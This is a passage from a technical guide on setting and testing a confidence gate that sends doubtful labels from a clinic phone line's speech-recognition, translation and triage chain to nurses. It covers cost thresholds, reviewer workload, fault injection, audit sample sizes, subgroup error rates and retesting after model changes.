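The rule needs a calibrated score because it compares p with a ratio of costs. If the score is six points too high, a threshold of 0.98 lets through calls with an 8% chance of error, four times the limit. However, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that the score only has to put each probability on the correct side of the limit. If it puts a call's chance of error at 1% when it is really 0.1%, the decision is the same, because both are below the 2% limit.

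Calibration near the limit is hard to check because errors there are rare. Among 200 calls with a score of about 0.98, the clinic would expect four wrong labels, but four errors would be compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%.

### What the phone line's gate costs

The present gate escalates 150 of the 1,000 calls and accepts 42 wrong labels, so its cost is 150 × 2 + 42 × 100 = 4,500. Suppose the clinic adds a transcript trigger, a rule that also escalates calls with a doubtful transcript. If the trigger sends another 100 calls to the nurses and catches 20 more errors, the cost falls to 250 × 2 + 22 × 100 = 2,700.

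These totals assume that reviewers correct every escalated error. The last column of the table shows the cost if they correct 80%.

| Policy | Calls reviewed | Wrong labels accepted | Cost | Cost if reviewers correct 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every label | 0 | 77 | 7,700 | 7,700 |
| Present gate | 150 | 42 | 4,500 | 5,200 |
| Present gate and transcript trigger | 250 | 22 | 2,700 | 3,800 |
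| Review every call | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 3,540 |
| Gate that catches 80% of all errors | 177 | 15 | 1,854 | 3,094 |

The trigger is a large improvement, but at these prices reviewing every call without a gate would cost even less. A gate costs less than full review only if its accepted error rate is below r / (qC). The trigger lowers the present gate's rate from 4.9% to 2.9%, which is still above the limit even for reviewers who correct 80% of errors. The gate in the last row has a rate of 1.8% and costs less than full review in both cost columns.

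The trigger in the example is also very good. Only 27 wrong labels began in the transcript, and the gate may already escalate some of them, so few triggers that use only the transcript would find 20 more. But a much weaker trigger would still save money, because its 100 extra reviews cost 200 and finding just three errors would save more than that.

### When nurses can review only a fixed number of calls

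If a clinic's nurses have time to review only 250 of every 1,000 calls, it should send them the 250 with the highest chance of error. Franc and colleagues prove that this problem has the same kind of solution as the cost rule, a threshold on the expected cost of an error. The number of reviews the nurses can do sets the threshold, so the score has to rank the calls correctly but doesn't need to be calibrated. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow's 1957 paper already covered both this case and the one with a fixed cost.

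Tied scores complicate this slightly. If 200 calls score below 0.90 and another 120 score exactly 0.90, no threshold will select exactly 250. Franc and colleagues solve this by choosing among the tied calls at random, so the gate would escalate 50 of the 120.

Calls also arrive one at a time, so the clinic can't rank a whole day's calls before deciding. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) analyse a gate whose reviewers have a queue. They count the extra waiting each review is expected to cause as part of its cost. If the nurses are free, a review might cost 2 and the limit would be 2%. If ten calls are waiting and one more adds 3 in delays, the cost rises to 5 and the limit to 5%. In their tests on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts could answer each question before the next arrived, but a large difference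 when they were slower.

This approach minimises total cost, but a call the gate would escalate on a quiet morning might not reach a nurse on a busy one. A clinic may prefer to hire more staff or keep a fixed threshold for calls that could be urgent.

Saketos and colleagues also show why a gate shouldn't simply learn its threshold from the nurses' corrections. The clinic learns the right label only for calls it escalates. If the gate wrongly treats a confidence level as safe, it accepts calls at that level, and the clinic gets no more evidence about them. Their method avoids this by using a deliberately low estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come in.

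Reviewers differ too, so it can matter which reviewer gets which case. Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, predicted each reviewer's chance of error on each case and assigned cases within workload limits. In fraud-detection tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, this method cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods.

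### One gate at the end, a gate at each stage or one combined score

A single gate on the classifier's confidence is the simplest design, but it misses most inherited errors. Separate gates on the ASR score, the QE score and the classifier's confidence can catch more of them, but they also raise more false alarms.

Suppose each of three gates wrongly escalates 5% of good calls and their false alarms are independent. A good call passes all three with probability 0.95³ = 85.7%, so together the gates escalate 14.3% of good calls. Of the 839 calls on the phone line where every stage was right, three such gates would escalate about 120, compared with 42 for one gate. If the false alarms aren't independent, the share could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, depending on how much they overlap. To keep the total at 5% with independent gates, the clinic would have to limit each gate to wrongly escalating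 about 1.7% of good calls, and each would then miss more errors.

Even perfect stage gates would needlessly escalate the 84 calls on which a stage failed but the label was still right. With a review weighted at 2 and an error at 100, catching all 77 wrong labels far outweighs those extra reviews, though they matter more when the nurses have little time.

A combined score fitted to end-to-end labels (see the previous section) can weigh the signals against one another. The table shows that section's example weights applied to two calls, with every threshold at 0.90.

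| | Call A | Call B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR score | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| QE score | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Classifier confidence | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Three separate gates | Accept | Escalate |
| Combined score | 0.895 | 0.988 |
| One gate on the combined score | Escalate | Accept |

Call A barely passes each gate, but its three marginal scores combined put it below the threshold. Call B has a weak ASR score, but in the labelled calls this mattered little when the other two scores were high.

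Stage gates are still useful because they can stop a call before the later stages run and show a nurse where the problem may be. They are also better for faults that make every later score meaningless, such as a recording with no speech. A sensible design uses one combined score for most decisions and a few separate checks for these faults.

*Failure Prediction in 2D Document Information Extraction with Calibrated Confidence Scores* (Kivimäki, Lebedev and Nurminen, 2023) describes an industrial example. Basware, a Finnish software company, extracts data from invoices with six image models that each locate every field. It processes an invoice automatically only if confidence is high for five important fields, including the invoice number, the tax and the total.

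Kivimäki and colleagues first trained a small network for each field to predict whether the extracted value was right. Because errors in different fields of the same invoice are related, the researchers then fed these networks' internal features, along with statistics on how well the six models agreed, into one model that predicted whether all five fields were right. They then calibrated its output. On about 24,000 test invoices, AUROC rose from 0.795 with the old confidence score to 0.911 with the new one.

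At the precision Basware required in production, the new score would raise the share of invoices processed automatically from 65.6% to 73.2%, so staff would have about 22% fewer invoices to check. The error rate among automated invoices would stay the same, but the number of errors would grow by about 12% because the system would accept more invoices. The test included only single-page invoices whose layout the system recognised, so the gain across all invoices could differ.

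### What the reviewer needs to see

Suppose the gate escalates the breathing call, but the nurse sees only the English text, "I can breathe well". The nurse will probably confirm the label "routine", because the nurse and the classifier are both relying on text that contains the transcription error. Adding the Spanish transcript would help a bilingual nurse find translation errors, but here the transcript itself is wrong ("Puedo respirar bien"), so the nurse could find the mistake only by listening to the recording.

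The cost figures depend on whether the nurses have the recording. If nurses with only the English text corrected every local error and no inherited ones, the present gate would cost 5,200. Adding the transcript trigger would raise the cost to 5,400, assuming the 20 errors it catches are all inherited, because the clinic would pay for 100 more reviews that corrected nothing. With the recording, the same trigger saves 1,800.

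Tools that help people judge a translation don't solve the problem. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese whether they would give patients machine-translated discharge instructions. One group saw a QE rating for each translation, and the other saw a back-translation into English. Physicians with QE ratings made better decisions overall, but those with back-translations caught more of the dangerous errors. Two of the nine translations that bilingual physicians considered a moderate or greater risk had the top QE rating. In the breathing call, a back-translation of the English text would match the faulty transcript, so it wouldn't reveal the error.

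Access to the original speech may not be enough to catch translation errors if the translation is easier to use. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) staged Spanish–English medical visits with 20 deliberate interpreter errors and recorded them for two AI scribes, programs that write notes from a conversation. Although the recordings included the patients' own Spanish, the scribes repeated eight and ten, respectively, of the ten errors in interpreting patients. They repeated three and two of the ten errors in interpreting clinicians. The sample is small and the study did not test nurses, but a hurried reviewer could easily make the same mistake by reading the translation and skipping the recording.

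What the nurse knows about the chain's output also matters. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (August 2025) tested the common assumption that people who are told an AI has abstained decide as they would without the AI. They gave each of 259 clinicians nine cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause and chose treatments.

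Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians the first three cases without AI predictions. For the other six, they randomly assigned clinicians to see either all of a model's predictions or only the reliable ones, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest. The results below are for 28 predictions that the researchers picked because they were nearly always wrong.

| What clinicians saw | Right treatment decisions | Treated a condition that was absent | Failed to treat a condition that was present |
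|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The wrong predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the model deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions prevented the unnecessary treatments but not the missed treatments. Diagnostic accuracy recovered to within two points of its level without AI. The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had passed a check on what the message meant. Clinicians still saw the model's predictions for the other conditions, which may also have drawn their attention away from the condition whose prediction was hidden.

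The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness might explain part of the rise in missed treatments. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two randomised groups, where the rates were 41% and 42%.

The phone line gives each call only one label, so its nurses would not see a partial set of predictions. Even so, the clinic shouldn't assume that an escalated call gets the same attention as one that never went through the chain. The safest procedure is for the nurse to listen to the recording and choose a label before seeing the chain's label or the reason for the escalation. The nurse can then use the transcript and its doubtful words as a second check. They can't replace listening, because omissions are especially hard to spot in a written draft, according to *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI-written medical notes.

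### Alternatives to a nurse's review

The system could read the transcript back and ask the caller to confirm it. This is easy to do, but people often miss recognition errors by ear. In *identifying speech input errors through audio only interaction*, participants missed more than half of the errors when they listened to the recognised text. Pauses between words helped, but playing the text again did not. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) cites a similar result, in which sighted people identified 38% of errors and blind people 42%.

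A check that finds 40% of errors can still be worthwhile if it costs little. Suppose a read-back costs 0.5 and a nurse's review costs 2 and always succeeds. The expected costs for a call are then:

- accept: 100p
- read back: 0.5 + 60p
- nurse: 2

Accepting is cheapest when the chance of error is below 1.25%, reading back is cheapest between 1.25% and 2.5%, and nurse review is cheapest above that. The clinic could therefore use read-backs for calls in the middle range, but only while the caller is still on the line.

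Asking callers to repeat themselves may help if a passing noise caused the error. It is less likely to help if the recogniser struggles with their accent, and it is a bad idea for someone who can't breathe. A direct question with a keypad answer, such as "Press 1 if you are having trouble breathing", avoids speech recognition but covers only the symptoms the clinic thought to ask about.

A second recogniser from an unrelated family needs nothing from the caller. The clinic would run the second transcript through the same MT system and classifier and compare the two labels. If they differ, the comparison doesn't show which is right, so the call still goes to a nurse. The second recogniser would replace the transcript trigger, but not the review. It would catch the breathing call if it transcribed "no", but it would miss any word that both recognisers got wrong.

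No published study seems to have tested this design as a gate. The closest evidence comes from Macháček and colleagues, who compared ways of marking errors in speech translations. A text-based estimator was better at finding errors that began in the translation, while a model with access to the audio was better at finding those that began in the speech. Both did far worse than human annotators, and the test used only 32 minutes of audio. The result supports adding a check that uses the recording, but a clinic would have to test a second recogniser on its own calls to find out how many errors it catches.

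## Testing the gate before use and after every change

Whichever design the clinic chooses, it needs to know how many wrong labels the gate accepts. It can measure this on ordinary calls before launch, insert faults to look for weaknesses that those calls rarely expose, and keep checking after launch.

### The curve of accepted error against acceptance

Once a nurse has labelled a random sample of calls that went through the whole chain, the clinic can draw a curve, using the procedure in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026):

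1. Sort the calls from the highest score to the lowest.
2. For each i from 1 to N, calculate the share of wrong labels among the top i calls.
3. Plot this accepted error rate against the acceptance rate, i/N.

No threshold can separate calls with the same score, so the clinic should plot only the points where the score changes. On the nurse's 1,000 calls, four points might be:

| Calls accepted | Local errors accepted | Inherited errors accepted | Accepted error rate |
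|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (all) | 35 | 42 | 7.7% |
| 850 (threshold 0.90) | 7 | 35 | 4.9% |
| 425 | 1 | 18 | 4.5% |
| 200 | 0 | 8 | 4.0% |

The error rate falls quickly at first because the lowest scores include most of the classifier's own mistakes. After that it barely falls, because the remaining inherited errors are spread evenly over the high scores. No threshold on this score will bring the accepted error rate below 2%, so the clinic needs a better score if it wants a rate that low.

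A gate that accepted calls at random would have an error rate of 7.7% however many calls it accepted. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses the same baseline for a system that identifies molecules. A gate that ranked calls perfectly would have an error rate of zero until the clinic accepted more than 923 calls.

The curve is unreliable where few calls are accepted. If the true error rate there is 4%, the top 30 calls will contain no errors 29% of the time, and the gate will look perfect. Pooling can also distort the curve. In the recipe for a combined score, each fifth of the calls is scored by a different fitted model, and a score of 0.95 may mean slightly different things from each model. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that a pooled curve can differ appreciably from the separate curves for this reason, so the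 clinic should draw both.

Papers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that the area gives too much weight to errors with very high confidence. When 1,000 cases are ranked by confidence, a wrong label at the top adds about eleven times as much to the area as one in the middle. They propose dividing the accepted errors by all cases, not just the accepted ones, which lowers that ratio to two. In their tests of 13 confidence scores, this substantially changed how the scores ranked on five of six data sets.

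For the phone line, their measure gives 42/1,000 = 4.2%, the chance that any caller gets a wrong label that nobody checks. The accepted error rate, 4.9%, is the chance that a label is wrong if the gate has accepted it. Both are useful at a chosen threshold, but an area under the curve averages over many thresholds that the clinic would never use. A clinic should compare two gates at the number of reviews its nurses can do.

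### Catch rates by origin

The clinic should also report the share of wrong labels that the gate escalates, separately for each origin, using oracle substitution to find where each error began. For the present gate, the counts from the 1,000 calls give these ranges:

| Where the error began | Wrong labels | Escalated | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 35 | 28 | 80% | 63% to 92% |
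| Transcript or translation | 42 | 7 | 17% | 7% to 31% |
| All | 77 | 35 | 45% | 34% to 57% |

The pooled catch rate of 45% hides the difference, and it can rise when the chain gets worse. If a poorer classifier makes 70 local errors and the gate still catches 80% of them, the pooled catch rate rises to 63 of 112 (56%), but the gate accepts 49 wrong labels instead of 42.

The clinic would need more data to compare inherited errors by where they began. If the gate caught 3 of the 27 that began in the transcript and 4 of the 15 that began in the translation, the rates would be 11% and 27%. Their intervals would overlap, at 2% to 29% and 8% to 55%, so the clinic couldn't tell which kind the gate catches more often.

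Some methods look for weak stages without using correct answers. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) alters the inputs to a system of several models and checks whether each model's output still obeys a rule, for example that a road sign keeps its label when the image becomes foggy. It then counts how often each model breaks a rule, among the runs in which at least one model does. On three image classifiers, the accuracy estimated this way was within two percentage points of the true accuracy.

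This is harder to interpret in a chain, because a changed transcript usually changes the translation too, and both stages then count as failures. Chowdhury and D'Souza also warn that the first model to break a rule may not be the source of the fault, since an earlier one can pass on an error that no rule covers. An output that is wrong both before and after the change breaks no rule. The method can find fragile stages with little work, but measuring catch rates by origin still requires the nurse's labels.

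### Inserting known faults

Some dangerous errors are so rare that a sample of 1,000 calls contains only a few. To test the gate on these errors, the clinic uses fault injection, which means inserting them on purpose. It takes calls that the chain labels correctly and the gate accepts, and runs each one twice, once unchanged and once with a single fault. It then counts how many faults make the label wrong and how many of those calls the gate escalates.

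| Where to insert it | Fault that can change the meaning | Harmless control |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Street noise, or silence in place of "no" | Slightly lower volume |
| Transcript | "warfarina" becomes "harina" | "eh" removed |
| Translation | "can't" becomes "can" | One word replaced by a synonym |

The controls test whether a gate escalates altered text simply because it reads oddly. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) provides a good model for the text faults. The researchers had a language model make eight kinds of change to accurate translations of COVID-19 texts. Five were minor, such as a misspelling, and three were critical, such as an omission or an altered meaning. Their quality estimator asks questions about the source text and compares the answers with those it gets from a back-translation. The answers' overlap averaged 0.815 after a misspelling and 0.496 after an altered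 meaning, so the estimator distinguished harmful changes from harmless ones.

The scores the clinic can test depend on where it inserts the fault. A hand-edited transcript has no genuine ASR confidence for the new word, so the clinic can use it to test only the scores of later stages. To test the ASR score, the clinic has to alter the recording so that the recogniser itself produces the error.

Recent experiments with language-model agents suggest that faults which leave a message readable deserve the most attention. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted faults into messages between agents and compared the results with matched fault-free runs. The study covered more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks. Of the 16,200 faults in the main experiment, they excluded 318 that had not reached the receiving agent. They called a failure silent if the run continued with no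 immediate sign of trouble.

| Fault | Silent share of the failures |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message sent again | 10.0% |
| Request for work never delivered | 2.3% |
| Final evidence never delivered, or too late | 0% |

The breathing call is a case of missing content, since the transcript lacks one word and still reads normally. But the 76.2% partly reflects how Zhou and colleagues defined success, which on some tasks required the expected evidence as well as a correct final answer. In their example of a silent failure, the answer was right and the run failed only because evidence was missing.

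*AgentCheck* (2026) reports a similar pattern for faults in the replies agents get from software tools. Five agents averaged about 9.2 out of 10 on outright tool failures and 4.8 on faulty data. A clinic that tests only crashes and timeouts would therefore overestimate how well its system handles faults.

Zhou and colleagues also found that workflows with a second route for the evidence succeeded in 53.0% of faulted runs, compared with about 3% for the other two designs. The fault was designed to affect only the first route, so the second carried a clean copy. A second recogniser on the phone line would receive the same noise as the first, so it should help less.

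Two further practices are worth copying. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) describes tests that measure how many components a fault reaches and how long it takes to detect, covering 23 faults, with 100 trials each, in a six-component system. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that marks every inserted fault in the run's ordinary log, so nobody later mistakes it for a real one.

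Inserted faults can't provide an accepted error rate, because the tester decides how often they occur. They also differ from natural errors in that real noise can damage several words at once and lower the confidence of their neighbours, while a hand-made fault changes one word in an otherwise clean call. A recogniser's own mistakes also tend to fit the sentence, which can make them harder to notice than a tester's random swap. If the gate fails to react to a lost negation, the clinic has found a real weakness. But the test covers only faults that somebody thought of, so a gate that catches them all may still miss other errors. Ki and colleagues also checked their method on naturally occurring errors in biomedical translations, and the clinic should likewise check its gate on the errors in its labelled sample.

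### Auditing accepted calls

Once the gate is in use, the nurses normally see only the calls it escalates, so they can't learn how many errors it accepts. The clinic therefore has to add a random sample of accepted calls to their queue, without telling them which calls are audits.

If the true error rate is p, the chance that the nurse finds no errors in an audit of n accepted calls is (1 − p)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* explains how to get an upper limit on p by setting this chance to 5% and solving for p. Because 0.99²⁹⁸ is just above 5% and 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below it, the clinic needs 299 error-free calls to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%.

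A good gate will often fail such a strict test. If its true rate is 0.5%, the chance of 299 calls without an error is only 22%. Larger samples that allow an error or two are fairer:

| Errors allowed | Calls needed to show a rate below 1% | Calls needed to show a rate below 2% | Chance of passing if the true rate is half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 149 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 236 | 32% |
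| 2 | 628 | 313 | 39% |

The clinic must choose the row before the audit starts. If it extends the sample each time it finds an error, it gets several chances to pass, and the 95% confidence no longer holds.

When the audit does find errors, the clinic should report a range. If 15 of 300 accepted calls have wrong labels, the observed rate is 5% and the exact 95% interval is 2.8% to 8.1%. The lower end is the error rate at which 15 or more errors would have a 2.5% chance. The upper end is the rate at which 15 or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, derives both from the beta distribution, which most spreadsheets include. For x errors in n calls, with x above zero:

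lower end = the 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1)

upper end = the 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

The more familiar formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives 2.5% to 7.5% here and understates the worst case. If the audit finds no errors, the formula gives a range of zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true value only 92.5% of the time in simulated tests with 100 questions. It recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which are usually a little narrower than the exact interval. The exact interval is more cautious because its coverage never falls below 95%.

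All of these formulas assume that the calls are independent. Ten calls from one patient with an unusual accent provide less information than ten calls from different patients, so the clinic should audit at most one call per patient.

#### Choosing and judging on different calls

The clinic must test a threshold on calls it didn't use to choose it. Suppose 20 candidate gates all have a true accepted error rate of 2%, and the clinic tries each on a different set of 300 accepted calls. The chance that at least one shows two errors or fewer, a rate of 0.7% at most, is 71%. If the clinic picks that gate and reports its result, the low error rate will be due to luck. When candidates are tested on the same calls, their error rates tend to be high or low together, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

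The clinic can avoid this by choosing the score and threshold on one set of calls and measuring the error rate on another, with no patient in both. *When should we trust the annotation?* describes the same check, which sets the threshold from a target error rate and then tests on held-out data whether the system meets that target. If the clinic adjusts the threshold after seeing the error rate on the second set, it needs a third set to measure the rate again.

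### Different groups of callers

An acceptable overall rate can hide a group that the gate serves badly. The phone line's totals could, for example, divide like this:

| Callers | Calls | Wrong labels before the gate | Accepted calls | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accents common in the ASR training data | 800 | 48 (6.0%) | 700 (87.5%) | 21 (3.0%) |
| Other accents | 200 | 29 (14.5%) | 150 (75.0%) | 21 (14.0%) |

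The gate halves the error rate for the first group and hardly changes it for the second, so the gap grows from 8.5 to 11 percentage points. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports this effect and calls it "insidious" because average accuracy usually improves at the same time. Gates worked well on models that were already equally accurate for all groups, which is a good reason to fix the recogniser before tuning the gate.

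The clinic should also compare acceptance rates across groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups, so a gate sends more of their cases to people. The extra review can make decisions safer or just make waits longer. Setting a separate threshold for each group can keep each group's error rate within a limit, but *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out that a group with more errors will then have fewer cases accepted.

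Stress tests should cover the groups too. *ACES* (2026) describes tests of a speech recogniser on seven accents. Disturbances aimed at the features that carry accent widened the gaps between groups more than random ones did. Trying to fix this by removing those features could make the gaps worse.

Each group needs its own sample. To show a rate below 1% for every combination of four accents, three levels of line quality and five topics, the clinic would need 60 × 299 = 17,940 error-free audits. Choosing a few groups in advance and treating each factor separately is more realistic. If the clinic compares 20 groups, one may well look unusually bad by chance, so the clinic should confirm that result on new calls.

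#### Good standard metrics and a poor gate

The groups should include one for each correct answer, such as urgent or routine. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) shows why. The researchers trained models to predict which of 25 conditions intensive-care patients had, using health records, chest X-rays or both. They then rejected the most uncertain predictions at a range of thresholds and averaged the performance on the rest. Their performance measures included AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients with a condition above those without it. They also used AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which puts more weight on finding the patients who have the condition.

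| Model | AUROC, all cases | AUROC, with rejection | AUPRC, all cases | AUPRC, with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.681 | 0.625 | 0.371 | 0.292 |
| X-rays only | 0.654 | 0.643 | 0.350 | 0.342 |
| Both (MeTra) | 0.707 | 0.661 | 0.399 | 0.333 |
| Both (DrFuse) | 0.726 | 0.677 | 0.418 | 0.352 |
| Both (MedFuse) | 0.739 | 0.705 | 0.449 | 0.396 |

Rejecting uncertain cases made the results worse for all five models, when it should have improved them. MedFuse had the best AUROC and a low calibration error of 2.08%, so a team relying on standard metrics would have had no warning of this.

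Lechuga López and colleagues blame overconfidence that doesn't show up in the overall calibration error. Among patients who had the condition, MedFuse's calibration error averaged 49.20%. That figure is weak evidence of overconfidence because it groups patients by their true diagnosis. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and a model gives every patient a probability of 0.10. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its calibration error among patients with the condition is 90 percentage points. The large errors therefore show mainly that the models gave low probabilities to many patients who were ill. If so, recalibration wouldn't help much, and MedFuse's AUROC with rejection did stay at 0.705 after temperature scaling. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised it to 0.764, though the gains varied between conditions and were rarely statistically significant.

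The models lost the ability to tell ill patients from healthy ones among the accepted cases, but the results don't show that a larger share of the accepted predictions was wrong. Rejecting uncertain cases may leave few patients with a rare condition, which automatically lowers AUPRC and makes AUROC unstable.

That loss would matter to a clinic. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 calls are urgent, and 25 of the 42 accepted errors are urgent calls labelled routine. The accepted error rate is still 4.9%, but half the urgent callers get a routine label that nobody checks. As well as the overall accepted error rate, the clinic should report the share of urgent calls that the gate accepts as routine.

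### Retesting after a change

Replacing a stage with a more accurate one can increase the number of errors the gate misses. In Kuhn and colleagues' comparison of nine recognisers, Amazon's had a WER of 8% and its confidence scores missed 44% of the errors. AssemblyAI's had a WER of 6%, but its scores missed 64%. Multiplying each WER by the share of errors missed gives about 3.5 undetected errors per 100 words for Amazon and 3.8 for AssemblyAI. These estimates are rough because WER includes omitted words and the detection figures don't. Still, a clinic that changed to the more accurate recogniser could end up with slightly more errors that its ASR score misses.

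Updates to the same model carry a similar risk. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines cases that an old version of a language model got right and its successor got wrong. After one update, a model that had correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal chose the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved.

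Sheng and Lu also tested which signals predict these new errors. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, measures of how much the old and new models' probabilities differed more often added useful information. No signal was best for every update, so the clinic can't assume that its existing score will catch the errors a new model introduces. The models tested had seven to nine billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

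The best test is to run the old and new chains on the same labelled recordings. Suppose a new recogniser fixes 30 of the 77 wrong labels and causes 13 new ones, leaving 60. If the gate accepts 45 of those 60, the clinic accepts three more errors than before, even though the chain makes fewer errors overall. Checking the 13 new errors one by one will often show why. The clinic should then refit the combined score, choose a new threshold and repeat the test on fresh calls.

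Suppliers can also change a hosted model without telling their customers. *Compound AI System Reliability* includes such a silent swap among the faults it covers. The clinic can watch for these changes by running a fixed set of recordings through the chain every day. If the transcripts, translations or scores change more than they normally do between runs, the clinic should treat the chain as new.

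### Acceptance checklist

| Check | The gate passes if |
|---|---|
| Test calls | They are a random sample of recordings, run through the exact chain that callers will reach |
| Right labels | A nurse chose them from the recordings without seeing the chain's labels |
| Separate data | No patient in the test set helped to fit the score or choose the threshold |
| Accepted error rate | The upper end of its 95% interval is below the clinic's limit (2% if a review costs 2 and an error costs 100) |
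| Catch rate by origin | The clinic has set a minimum for each stage, and every stage meets it |
| Urgent calls | The share accepted as routine is below a limit that clinical staff have set |
| Inserted faults | It escalates most calls in which a lost negation, wrong drug name or wrong dose changes the label, and few of the harmless controls |
| Missing speech | It escalates silent recordings and recordings that contain only noise |
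| Groups | Error and acceptance rates are within set limits for each accent, line quality and topic chosen in advance |
| Workload | The nurses can review the expected escalations and the audit calls on a busy day |
| Audits | Nurses check a random sample of accepted calls every week, and a named person reads the results |
| Stopping rule | The clinic has written down the audit result at which every call goes to a nurse |
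| Changes | The clinic records the version of every stage, and any new model, prompt, setting or supplier triggers a retest |
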